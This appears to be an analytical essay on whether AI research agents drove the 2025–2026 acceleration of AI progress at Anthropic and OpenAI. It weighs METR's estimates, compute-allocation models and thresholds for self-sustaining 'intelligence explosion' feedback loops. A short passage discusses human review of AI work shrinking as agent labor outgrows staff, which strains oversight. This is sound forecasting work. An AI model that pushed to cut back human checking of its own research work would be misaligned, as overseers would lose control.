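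OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o, and the 22-point gain was one of the largest advances of the period. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed it.

### Why loss bends when the indexes do not

The opposite happened in 2026. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, a similar measure from METR, shows a break at the same time. This mismatch does not contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concerns a change in one company's scores in October 2025. But it needs explaining, since better base models should usually become better finished models.

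On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a short note, which Techkoll summarized. Models differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers. Benchmarks don't limit how much a model writes, so one that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score much higher than another built on the same base model. A company can therefore raise its scores by improving its base models, their use of output, or both.

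In this account, OpenAI's gains between 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output, and its recent gains come more from pretraining. The index would keep rising along roughly the same line even though the source of the gains had changed. Kinniment and colleagues present this as one possible explanation, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

The hypothesis requires pretraining to have contributed only a small share of earlier gains in ECI score. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If each unit of improvement in loss adds a fixed number of points, and loss is now falling seven times as fast, then pretraining contributed at most 2 points a year before the break, because seven times any larger amount would exceed 14. Even if it contributed the full 2 points, gains from other sources would have to have fallen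 from 12 points a year to zero. At METR's lower estimate of a fourfold change, pretraining could have contributed up to 3.5 points a year.

Gains from reinforcement learning are unlikely to have stopped just as pretraining improved. More plausibly, better prediction of OpenAI's code may add few points on general benchmarks, or the gains may appear later, once OpenAI has done as much reinforcement learning on the new base models as on the old ones. The second possibility can be tested, because if the gains are delayed, the ECI should bend upward during 2027.

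dprkay raises another possibility about the indexes themselves. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks. That feedback could favor straight lines even when ability is accelerating. If so, the loss would be the more faithful series, though it measures a narrower ability.

Other measures from 2025 and 2026 have also departed from their earlier trends, including METR's time horizons and the TasteVal compute multiplier. The table compares how often those two double.

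| Series | When the slope changed | Later pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score, all developers | mid-to-late 2024 | about 2× |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9× |
| TasteVal compute multiplier | December 2025 | 4.7× |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI's models | February 2026 | 7.1× |
| METR time horizons | between the 2019–2025 trend and 2026 | 1.9× |

The breaks are spread over about a year and a half. If one change in how laboratories do research had caused them all, they should be closer together, even allowing for a few months between better research and better models. The spread suggests several separate accelerations, some of which began before AI agents could do much research. The ratios also can't be ranked, because a 7× change in log-perplexity and a 2× change in index points are in different units.

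### Records of research output

All of these series measure models. If AI is speeding up research, the speedup should also be visible in the research itself, some of which is public. METR's *Notes*, its collection of rough research updates, includes two attempts to look for it there.

An April 2026 note uses the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that METR adapted into a constrained version for Opus 5.5. METR classified the contributions by whether they came from people or agents. The contest suits this purpose better than any benchmark score because its goal stays fixed, each record has a date, and contestants publish their code, so anyone can see what changed and often who changed it.

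A falling record is still an imperfect measure of research speed. Contestants find the easiest savings first, so each further 1% takes more work. The number of people and agents trying also changes from month to month. A steady pace of new records could therefore coincide with a large increase in research labor, offset by diminishing returns. An abrupt series of records might only reflect the arrival of new contestants. The contest also covers training only one tiny model, where an experiment takes minutes on a few chips. Experiments at a frontier laboratory are far larger, so a shortage of compute would hold back progress much more there.

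*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks more broadly at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. Changes in effort also distort these counts, since researchers who get a cheap new tool will look harder. But unlike gains in an index, the discoveries are valuable in themselves.

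The largest results came after that note. In November 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. In early December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that the four-dimensional sphere has only one smooth structure. A mathematician who saw only these results would conclude that progress had broken sharply from its trend.

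A burst of discoveries can also come from steady improvement. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve, and that AI ability rises by half a standard deviation every year. If AI starts three standard deviations below the average problem, it can solve about one problem. It solves about 5 more in the first year, 17 in the second and 44 in the third. The yearly count roughly triples each year, although ability rises at a constant rate, because each gain in ability reaches a range of difficulty that contains more problems.

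The mathematical results therefore show how capable the systems have become, but they are weak evidence on whether the pace of improvement has changed. The number of proofs would indicate a break from the earlier trend only if it rose faster than steady improvement predicts. Making that prediction requires knowing how difficult the remaining open problems are, and mathematicians often learn this only once they have a proof.

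## How much of the acceleration comes from AI labor

Anthropic's models could have started improving faster even if AI had done none of the company's research. Anthropic might have moved to bigger training runs, tested more ideas on more chips, scaled up a young training method or tuned its models more closely to benchmarks. Its researchers might also have had an unusually good year. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. According to Bot Mutiny, METR called that judgment substantially uncertain.

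If AI accounted for 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.74× the old one. This figure takes 80% of the doubling's logarithm (2^0.8), which makes more sense than taking 80% of the extra pace (1.8×) because speedups from different causes usually multiply. Shares of a logarithm also add up to 100% when several causes act together. The result matches the AI-driven pace of 1.7× that Lifland and colleagues derived.

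### What METR could rule out

METR saw Anthropic's own figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, Todd's suggestion that Anthropic might have raised training compute unusually fast for Mythos, which would bring forward gains that the company could not keep repeating. Mythos could still be much larger than earlier models if Anthropic used a larger share of its training compute on it while the total grew at its normal rate.

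METR also thought that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its internal capabilities index have risen about 14 points a year faster than before. If AI now supplies 80% of those extra points, other causes supply about 3. If AI supplied only a third at the start and the pace has been steady since, other causes supplied about 9 then, so their contribution must have fallen by about 6 points while AI's rose by the same amount. Otherwise, the pace rose during the year, as dprkay's analysis suggests. In either case, the 80% applies to October 2026, and AI's share of the whole year's extra progress must be lower.

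Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR published its view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The 80% therefore mostly reflects AI making people faster.

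Two details of the process affect how much to trust a judgment like this. One METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety work before METR had reached any conclusion about it. That check might have helped answer the most detailed objection to the 80%, which is about compute.

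### Reinforcement learning from a low base

A laboratory can improve its models faster without growing its training compute any faster, by changing how it uses that compute. Laboratories at first used little of it for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 2% of a laboratory's training compute, the total grows 4× a year, and the laboratory increases reinforcement learning compute 20× a year. Reinforcement learning's share reaches 10% after one year and 50% after two. After that the share can at most double, so the laboratory gets about two years of unusually fast gains before its progress slows.

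Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the current acceleration may be temporary and of this kind. Popst says the industry's index scores began rising faster at least 18 months before coding agents helped researchers, and doubts that AI made anyone at a laboratory faster before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested, and reasoning models seem to be the cause.

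nostalgebraist, who suspects that OpenAI's 2024 speedup reached Anthropic a year late, adds that nobody credited coding agents the first time, because agents were too weak.

This explains well how the faster pace began, and it fits METR's view of late 2025. It explains less about October 2026. METR had Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration, but the public can't see how quickly Anthropic scaled the method up.

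Benchmark tuning seems less important. It raises the slope only if a company tunes more heavily every year, and METR thought Anthropic might tune less than its competitors. Progress also sped up on METR's own time horizon tasks and on TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published after Anthropic had released the best model they tested. Companies could still have trained on similar tasks, so tuning may explain some of the change.

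### Human discoveries behind Mythos

In the April 2026 system card for its Mythos model, Anthropic described the gains it could identify as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

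The people who made a discovery probably know whether an AI model proposed it. They are less likely to notice small amounts of help across many experiments, such as faster debugging of ideas that failed. The statement also leaves out any gains that Anthropic could not identify. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer this answer, since its safety policy requires it to assess whether AI is speeding up research.

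The statement is consistent with the 80%, because the research behind Mythos used weaker models. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. AI could have contributed little to Mythos and a great deal to later models.

Estimates of researcher uplift allow a rough check on how much of the acceleration comes from AI labor. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, AI labor accounts for the following shares of a doubled pace of AI progress under Greenblatt's formula.

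| Researcher uplift | Overall speedup from AI labor | Share of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Greenblatt's guess, April) | 1.2× | 24% |
| 2.5× (Kwa's central estimate, July) | 1.4× | 52% |
| 3.9× | 1.7× | 80% |
| 5.3× | 2× | 100% |

These figures apply only at the start of a speedup. After six months at a 1.7× pace, researchers would need an uplift of about 7× to sustain it. So either the uplift had grown well beyond Kwa's estimate by October, or something else was contributing to the speedup.

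### Tadepalli's reply

The acceleration could also come from experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a laboratory has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they speed up. Researchers with coding agents can pursue many more ideas, but those ideas are of little use until they are tested, which takes compute.

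Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights, so research effort is L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labor and K is experiment compute. One more chip then adds value in proportion to

0.45 × (L/K)^0.55

and the laboratory keeps adding chips until this value falls to the cost of a chip. If neither the cost of a chip nor the value of progress changes, L/K has to stay constant. An uplift of U therefore leads the laboratory to use U times as much experiment compute, and research effort rises by

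U^0.55 × U^0.45 = U

On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which gives 44% for AI labor and 36% for compute. METR did not attribute the other 20% to AI.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that research compute could still have grown faster. Some of METR's interviews suggest that it did. One researcher said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another said they were now limited by ideas and compute rather than code. METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can use more of it.

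Tadepalli's account also makes a doubled pace easier to reconcile with the lower estimates of uplift. Doubling overall progress requires an uplift of 5.3× if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5×, Kwa's estimate, if compute rises in proportion. After six months at the doubled pace, the required uplift is 14× in the first case and 4.2× in the second, but the second case also requires 4.2 times as much experiment compute as the old path would have provided.

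### What extra chips cost

The 55–45 split assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, which is probably false, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A laboratory that buys more chips may have to pay more for each one or wait. If it instead takes chips away from training and customers, it has to give up increasingly valuable uses.

If the cost of one more chip rises by a fixed factor each time experiment compute doubles, the laboratory stops adding chips sooner, and labor accounts for more of the acceleration.

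| Rise in the cost of a chip per doubling of experiment compute | Labor's share of the joint gain | METR's 80%, divided into AI labor and compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% and 36% |
| 1.5× | 72% | 57% and 23% |
| 2× | 77% | 62% and 18% |
| 2.5× | 81% | 64% and 16% |
| 4× | 85% | 68% and 12% |

Tadepalli calculates that labor reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5× with every doubling, which agrees with the fourth row. Even then, compute would account for all of the remaining 20%, leaving nothing for reinforcement learning or human discoveries. If labor and compute are complements, a lab gains more by matching extra labor with chips, and labor's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises 4× per doubling. The researcher who mentioned being held back by compute was describing something like this case.

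The derivation also assumes that Anthropic lets its research budget grow, which matters as much as the assumption about the cost of chips. With these weights, a laboratory on a fixed budget would spend 45% of it on experiment compute whatever the uplift, so compute would not rise and AI labor would keep the full 80%.

Anthropic's budget was not fixed, since it spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half of the year. But a good part of that money went to serving customers, and chips that arrived in the summer came too late to affect most of the models METR scored. Total compute also limits how far research compute could rise. If Anthropic's total compute stayed on its earlier trend, research compute could reach 2.5 times its own earlier trend only if it started below 40% of the total.

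A cost that rises by about half with each doubling seems plausible for a company that can raise money easily but has to wait for data centers. That would give AI labor a little over half of the acceleration and compute a little under a quarter, though these shares are only as reliable as the guess about cost.

### How fast a laboratory can move its chips

Anthropic might also have been slow to adjust its compute allocation. Tadepalli says that for labor to get 80% of the joint gain, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if laboratories did not review their compute allocation constantly.

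If the uplift grew at a constant rate for twelve months, a company that had made only a third of the adjustment would be eight months behind. That is a long delay for a laboratory that can move chips between jobs in days. Managers would not need to know the uplift to see that they should adjust, because the queue of waiting experiments would grow. Anthropic had signed contracts for most of its total capacity long before, but the contracts don't fix how it divides the chips.

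METR's figure could still be right under different weights, since labor would get about 90% of the joint gain if its weight were 0.9. Tadepalli considers that weight implausible because Epoch AI estimates that laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a labor weight below 0.55. With a weight between a third and a half, which fits the evidence better, AI labor would account for only 27% to 40% of the whole acceleration, assuming chips at a constant cost.

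### Whether the added compute is AI's contribution

METR may have counted the extra compute as part of AI's effect. Tadepalli suggests this as a charitable reading, because the extra chips became useful only once AI had sped up the researchers.

Suppose AI agents provide an uplift of 2.5× and experiment compute also rises 2.5×, so that software progress is 2.5 times as fast. If the laboratory lost its agents but kept the extra chips, software progress would fall to 1.5 times the old pace, eliminating 66% of the gain. If it kept the agents but lost the extra chips, the pace would fall to 1.7 times the old one, eliminating 56% of the gain. These percentages add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more valuable, so there is no single correct share for either.

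If the question is what would have happened had AI never learned to do research, the extra compute does count as AI's contribution, except for whatever Anthropic would have bought anyway. It probably would have bought some of it, since its revenue was growing more than fourfold a year and competitors were expanding too. That part should not count as AI's contribution under either method.

Anthropic's safety policy requires the narrower count because its threshold excludes any speedup from extra compute. In the July note for METR, Kwa wrote of an earlier figure that increases in compute do not count toward Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. If AI labor supplied 44% of a doubling, it alone would have sped up progress about 1.36×, compared with 1.74× if it supplied all of METR's 80%. Excluding compute could therefore determine whether Anthropic has met its threshold,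 although the policy requires only a plausible link to AI, which gives the company a lot of discretion.

The narrower count also matters to governments. If extra compute caused a third of the acceleration, limits on research compute would slow progress more than one would expect from the 80% figure. Tadepalli argues that this strengthens the case for rules such as the AI Futures Project's proposed caps on research and training compute. But such caps would slow progress even under METR's reading, because faster researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same limited supply of chips.

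### OpenAI's backlog

gw attributes the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses to two years of human research arriving at once after pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's published data show such a stall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

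AI labor can't easily explain when the improvement began. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only about 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and the research behind the first improved models must have been done before then.

Agents may still have helped OpenAI's staff combine and debug two years of accumulated ideas much faster than they could have by hand. In that case, the gains came from human research, and AI labor determined how quickly they arrived. gw's account cannot rule this out, but it does mean the sevenfold break should not count as a sevenfold effect of AI.

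The flat stretch may be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published losses don't correct for this, the newer models would probably look worse than they were, because longer tokens are harder to predict. The stall and the later catch-up would then both be smaller than they appear. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also worried that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

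### Data that would settle it

The most useful missing data is how much compute Anthropic has given to experiments each month since early 2025. If that amount stayed on its earlier trend, Tadepalli's decomposition fails and most of METR's 80% can still be attributed to AI labor. If it rose above the trend in step with the uplift, close to half of that 80% should be attributed to compute. Anthropic could publish the series as an index, with the first month set to 100, without revealing how many chips it has.

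Total spending cannot replace a record of spending on experiments over time. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that the final training run is only the last step in a long process, which also includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released. They drew new evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's listing showed investors its compute bill, but its spending on experiments would be far more informative here.

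Comparing laboratories would help separate the effect of AI labor from that of methods each company scaled up at a different time. If agents are the main cause of the acceleration, companies that use them heavily should speed up at about the same time. OpenAI's researchers use agents intensively, yet the slope of its index scores has doubled only once, in 2024. This is evidence against a large effect at OpenAI so far, unless fading gains from reinforcement learning have hidden it. Laboratories also learn from each other's models and publications, which would make the comparison less clear.

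Another test is the delay between using a new model internally and releasing better ones. Researchers would have needed time to test ideas with Mythos and then complete a large training run, so the first models to benefit fully from it would have appeared around autumn 2026, at the end of the year METR studied. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was only about a point above the old trend, as expected given this delay.

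If AI labor is the main cause of the speedup, Anthropic's scores should rise even faster in 2027, as research done with Mythos and its successors reaches finished models. If most of the speedup came from reinforcement learning, the rise should slow again as the method takes up a normal share of compute. Anthropic could get an answer sooner by giving each new model to randomly chosen research teams several weeks before the others and comparing how much the teams' discoveries improve training. It would also have to hold each team's experiment compute fixed, or the comparison would again mix the effect of the model with that of extra chips.

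## Whether AI labor can keep growing faster than money and chips

Part of the recent growth in AI research labor comes from giving agents a larger share of the chips, and that can't continue. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. No share can grow at that pace for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Once a laboratory has given its agents all the chips it can spare, their labor can outgrow the chip supply only if they do more research per chip every year.

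Newer chips provide some of that gain, and better software provides the rest. AI research labor now helps produce that software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, who then improve the software further. How long AI labor can outgrow money and chips depends largely on how strong this feedback loop is.

### When better software speeds itself up

The research production function gives an exact condition:

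S' = S^(1−b) × (L^a × K^(1−a))^c

S is software, L is labor, K is experiment compute, and the exponents are the weight of labor (a), the returns to effort (c) and the rate at which ideas get harder to find (b). Imagine a laboratory where AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. If software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research, L is proportional to S, and the growth rate of software becomes

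S'/S = constant × S^(a×c − b)

If a × c is greater than b, each software improvement makes the next one come faster. If a × c is smaller, progress slows even though AI labor keeps increasing.

The table compares two laboratories, both with Greenblatt's labor weight of 0.55 and c equal to 1. Software initially doubles in eight months at both, which is close to the common estimate of 3× a year. The laboratories differ only in b, and both values of b lie within Kwa's range of educated guesses.

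| | Ideas get harder slowly (b = 0.4) | Ideas get harder quickly (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software | 8 months | 8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.3 months | 16 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.1 months | 38 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.4 years | 16.4 years |

When b is 0.4, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so an infinite series of doublings would take less than seven years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No laboratory could reach infinite capabilities, because some input that the equation leaves out would run short first. The researchers use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker claim that progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute.

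Dividing the condition by b gives a × (c/b) > 1. Because c/b is the ratio of software growth to effort growth, a loop in which effort has grown 3× a year sustains itself only if software has improved at least this fast:

| Weight of labor | c/b needed | Software progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 27× a year |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16× a year |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9× a year |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 7.4× a year |
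| 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.8× a year |

Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of software progress for all methods combined, 3.5× and 10× a year. At 3.5×, the condition fails in every row. At 10×, it holds if labor's weight is about 0.48 or more, which is near the top of the range that best fits the evidence.

The assumption that labor is proportional to S could understate or overstate how fast labor grows. Labor might grow faster than S because better software can make each agent more capable as well as reduce the compute it needs. But some software progress only makes training more efficient, and a model that took less compute to train doesn't necessarily take less to run. The condition also applies to a laboratory where AI does all the research labor. If AI supplies half of the labor, a 1% increase in AI labor raises the total by only about 0.5%, and the feedback loop is half as strong.

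### Acceleration below the threshold

Chips are not fixed, and that changes the outlook a great deal. Suppose a laboratory's chips of every kind grow 3× a year, labor has a weight of 0.55 and c/b is 1, so the loop cannot sustain itself. When people did all the research and their number grew 1.5× a year, software improved about 2× a year. After AI takes over the labor, the steady growth rate of software becomes

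growth of S = (c/b) × growth of chips / (1 − a × c/b)

with growth rates again expressed as natural logarithms. This comes to ln 3 / 0.45 = 2.44, or 11.5× a year, which makes software progress 3.4 times as fast as before. With a labor weight of 0.4 it would be 2.2 times as fast.

Progress speeds up because labor now grows with both chips and software, whereas it used to grow only with hiring. Progress then settles at the new pace. With chips growing 3× a year and software improving 11.5×, AI labor grows roughly 34× a year, and it keeps growing faster than chips for as long as the number of chips rises. If chips grew only 1.5× a year, software would improve about 2.5× a year, just 1.3 times the old pace. If the number of chips stopped growing, progress would fade.

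So a laboratory could speed up for years without crossing the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction with a number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 their effects weaken. Burtsev adds that a laboratory can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that more productive research can speed up a laboratory's progress without pushing it across. The doubled pace METR found at Anthropic therefore can't show which side of the threshold the company is on.

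### Estimates of the loop's strength

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated c/b from the historical rate of software progress and the growth in the number of human researchers. They found that c/b is probably above 1, so the loop would sustain itself if labor were the only input. The weight of labor, a, is the most doubtful part, because experiment compute was growing too. With Ho and Whitfill's c/b of 0.96 and a labor weight of one-third, a × c/b is only 0.32.

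The AI Futures Model has more inputs, including how much coding AI can do, how good its research taste is, and experiment compute. Its December 2025 update moved the forecast date for fully automated coding several years later than in the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Mowshowitz judges that the speedup at Anthropic in 2026 is several months ahead of the project's *AI 2027* scenario, which is evidence against the later date.

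The growth of research taste may be the model's most doubtful parameter. The TasteVal trend comes from only eight small tasks, yet it moved the model's date for superintelligence by about a year and a half. Kwa's model for METR, a simplified version with eight parameters, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

### How much research a capability point buys

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the strength of the loop. Doubling training compute has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software does the same. With their c/b of 1, the loop sustains itself if doubling software also doubles research effort, which works out to about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

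For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of that period and the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported at the end, each point added about 9%. Doubling software would then raise research effort by about half, so the loop would not sustain itself. The real gain was probably smaller, because staff overrate their uplift and labor is only one part of research effort. If labor's weight is 0.55, the 9% falls to about 5%.

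The research effort that each point adds is the most uncertain quantity. METR, in its note on the paper, calls the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. The paper suggests estimating the effort added per point by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running agents by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work used 12% of its research compute gives at most 3.6% per point. A laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running agents to reach 15%.

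Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return per point is rising, which seems likely as agents take over whole tasks, but Anthropic's surveys do not show this. Staff put their uplift at about 4× in the spring and 12× in October, while the company's models gained roughly 15 points, which implies that uplift grew about 7% per point. This is weak evidence because the October figure came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, as Brinsa describes.

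The table puts these estimates on one scale, the equivalent of a × c/b, where the loop sustains itself above 1.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, with labor as the only input | probably above 1 |
| Labor weight of 0.55, software improving 10× a year | 1.15 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 4× uplift counted in full | 0.56 |
| Ho and Whitfill's ratio, labor weight of one-third | 0.32 |
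| Cunningham and colleagues, 4× uplift with a labor weight of 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, spending method with a 12% share | 0.12 to 0.23 |

The rows from Cunningham and colleagues describe AI as it was in 2026, while the others describe a laboratory in which AI already does all the research labor. The low figures for 2026 could therefore rise a lot as AI takes over more of the work. They also depend on c/b being 1. If software has improved 10× a year, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the 9% would exceed it. The loop was probably not self-sustaining in 2026, but the estimates are too rough to show how far below the threshold it was.

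### Erdil's case for a slower course

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize, expects much slower progress than the faster forecasting models predict. Erdil thinks people who expect an explosion give too much credit to research labor. Software improved while experiment compute, training runs and data were all growing enormously, so its history can't show what a huge supply of AI researchers would achieve on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu for the possibility that a lack of good data will hold AI models back.

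Some of the best support for this view comes from work on how algorithms improve at different scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5× a year for small models and 2.5× a year for frontier-sized ones. To illustrate an extreme case, they use the equation

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, doubling T alone doubles C, and doubling both quadruples it. In such a world AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for larger training runs before the discoveries did any good.

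Anthropic's pace roughly doubled over the year while its training compute grew no faster than before. This is evidence against the extreme version, although faster growth in experiment compute may explain part of the gain. Forecasters with moderate views also expected too little. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15× to 1.3× for 2026. Erdil's argument is more persuasive about a later period. While labs' chip supply grows 3× a year, AI researchers have new compute to test their ideas on. If that growth slows before the loop can sustain itself, progress will slow too.

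### The limits on money and chips

Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing 4× a year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in 2029 and $10 trillion in 2030, around a third of today's US GDP. Spending growth must therefore slow within a few years, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP. They also report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion fell through over three years, which is modest compared with Anthropic's $630 billion in computing contracts.

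Laboratories could compensate by taking chips from customers, but customers help pay for the next chips. For example, a laboratory with 100 chips might use 60 for customers and 40 for research, and earn enough revenue to triple its chips each year. If it cuts the customers' share to 30%, research gets 70 chips at once, but the total now only doubles each year. After one year research has 140 chips, compared with 120 under the original split. After two years it has 280, compared with 360. Outside investment can postpone this slowdown, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it pays for most laboratory spending. A laboratory that expected AI to transform research within a year might accept the slower growth anyway.

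The cost of running agents also limits how much work is worth giving them. METR's expenditure horizon, covered in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, measures when agents become more expensive than people. Efficiency gains can push that point back. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average, so a chip can do about 1.35 times as much of the same work. But the 30% rise in the price of compute that Todd found in early 2026 offsets most of this gain, leaving the work about 4% cheaper.

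### The limits on research itself

Brinsa reports that a researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Agents have removed much of that delay, but they can't make a training run finish sooner. If an idea takes two days to implement and five days to test, instant coding shortens the cycle from seven days to five, a speedup of 1.4×. With enough chips, ten independent experiments can run at the same time, but ten that each depend on the previous result would take 50 days, down from 70.

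The same limit applies to whole models. If a new base model needs four months of training, at most three generations fit into a year, however fast the researchers work. Labs can soften this limit by improving finished models with more reinforcement learning between pretraining runs. Better judgment also helps, since a researcher who picks the right experiment first needs to run fewer experiments. But longer training runs for larger models would tighten the limit.

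Human review is scarce because agent labor can grow faster than the staff who check it. If agent labor grew 4.6× a year and staff 2.7×, Anthropic's six agent hours for every employee hour would become about 10 after one year and 17 after two. People would have to check a shrinking share of the work and rely on AI reviewers for the rest. A laboratory could make this change quickly, so human review limits the pace only as long as managers insist that people understand the results, and that limit would disappear when checking was most important.

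Returns may also saturate, because AI helps with some parts of model development more than others. Agents do well where a computer can check the answer, such as making the code that runs on chips more efficient. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if this code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. Suppose a model's compute is split equally between two processes, and agents can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 10 cuts the total by a factor of 1.8, and cutting it by a factor of 100 cuts the total by a factor of just under 2. Progress looks self-sustaining until the first process uses almost no compute, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt".

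AI's research skill could also grow faster than its other abilities. The loop requires only that models get better at finding new algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Agents would then advance quickly in software, mathematics and other areas with checkable answers, but improve more slowly at messier work. Even this narrow acceleration would strain human oversight of AI development.

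### What METR foresaw for the next twelve months

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further in the twelve months after October 2026. Lorica and Mowshowitz both count this among the assessment's central findings. METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers and studied its training data, so its finding deserves more weight than an outsider's guess about experiment compute.

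Outsiders can't see the reasoning behind it because the redactions covered the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, Bot Mutiny notes. METR also had to judge how far future models would remove current limits without testing the strongest existing models, which it did not ask to test, according to Brinsa.

The twelve-month period that METR considered also matters. Laboratories sign contracts for chips years ahead, so money and power are unlikely to run short at Anthropic before late 2027, and limits on spending growth become severe around 2029, well after that period. A year without bottlenecks does not mean that the loop has reached the threshold for sustaining itself, because a growing chip supply can speed up progress below that threshold.

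Some forecasts extrapolate much further from the same evidence. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. METR's finding removes one objection to these forecasts but doesn't confirm them. Todd's forecast also assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the recent ones, although choosing questions and deciding what to scale have proved harder.

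### Waiting before using a new model

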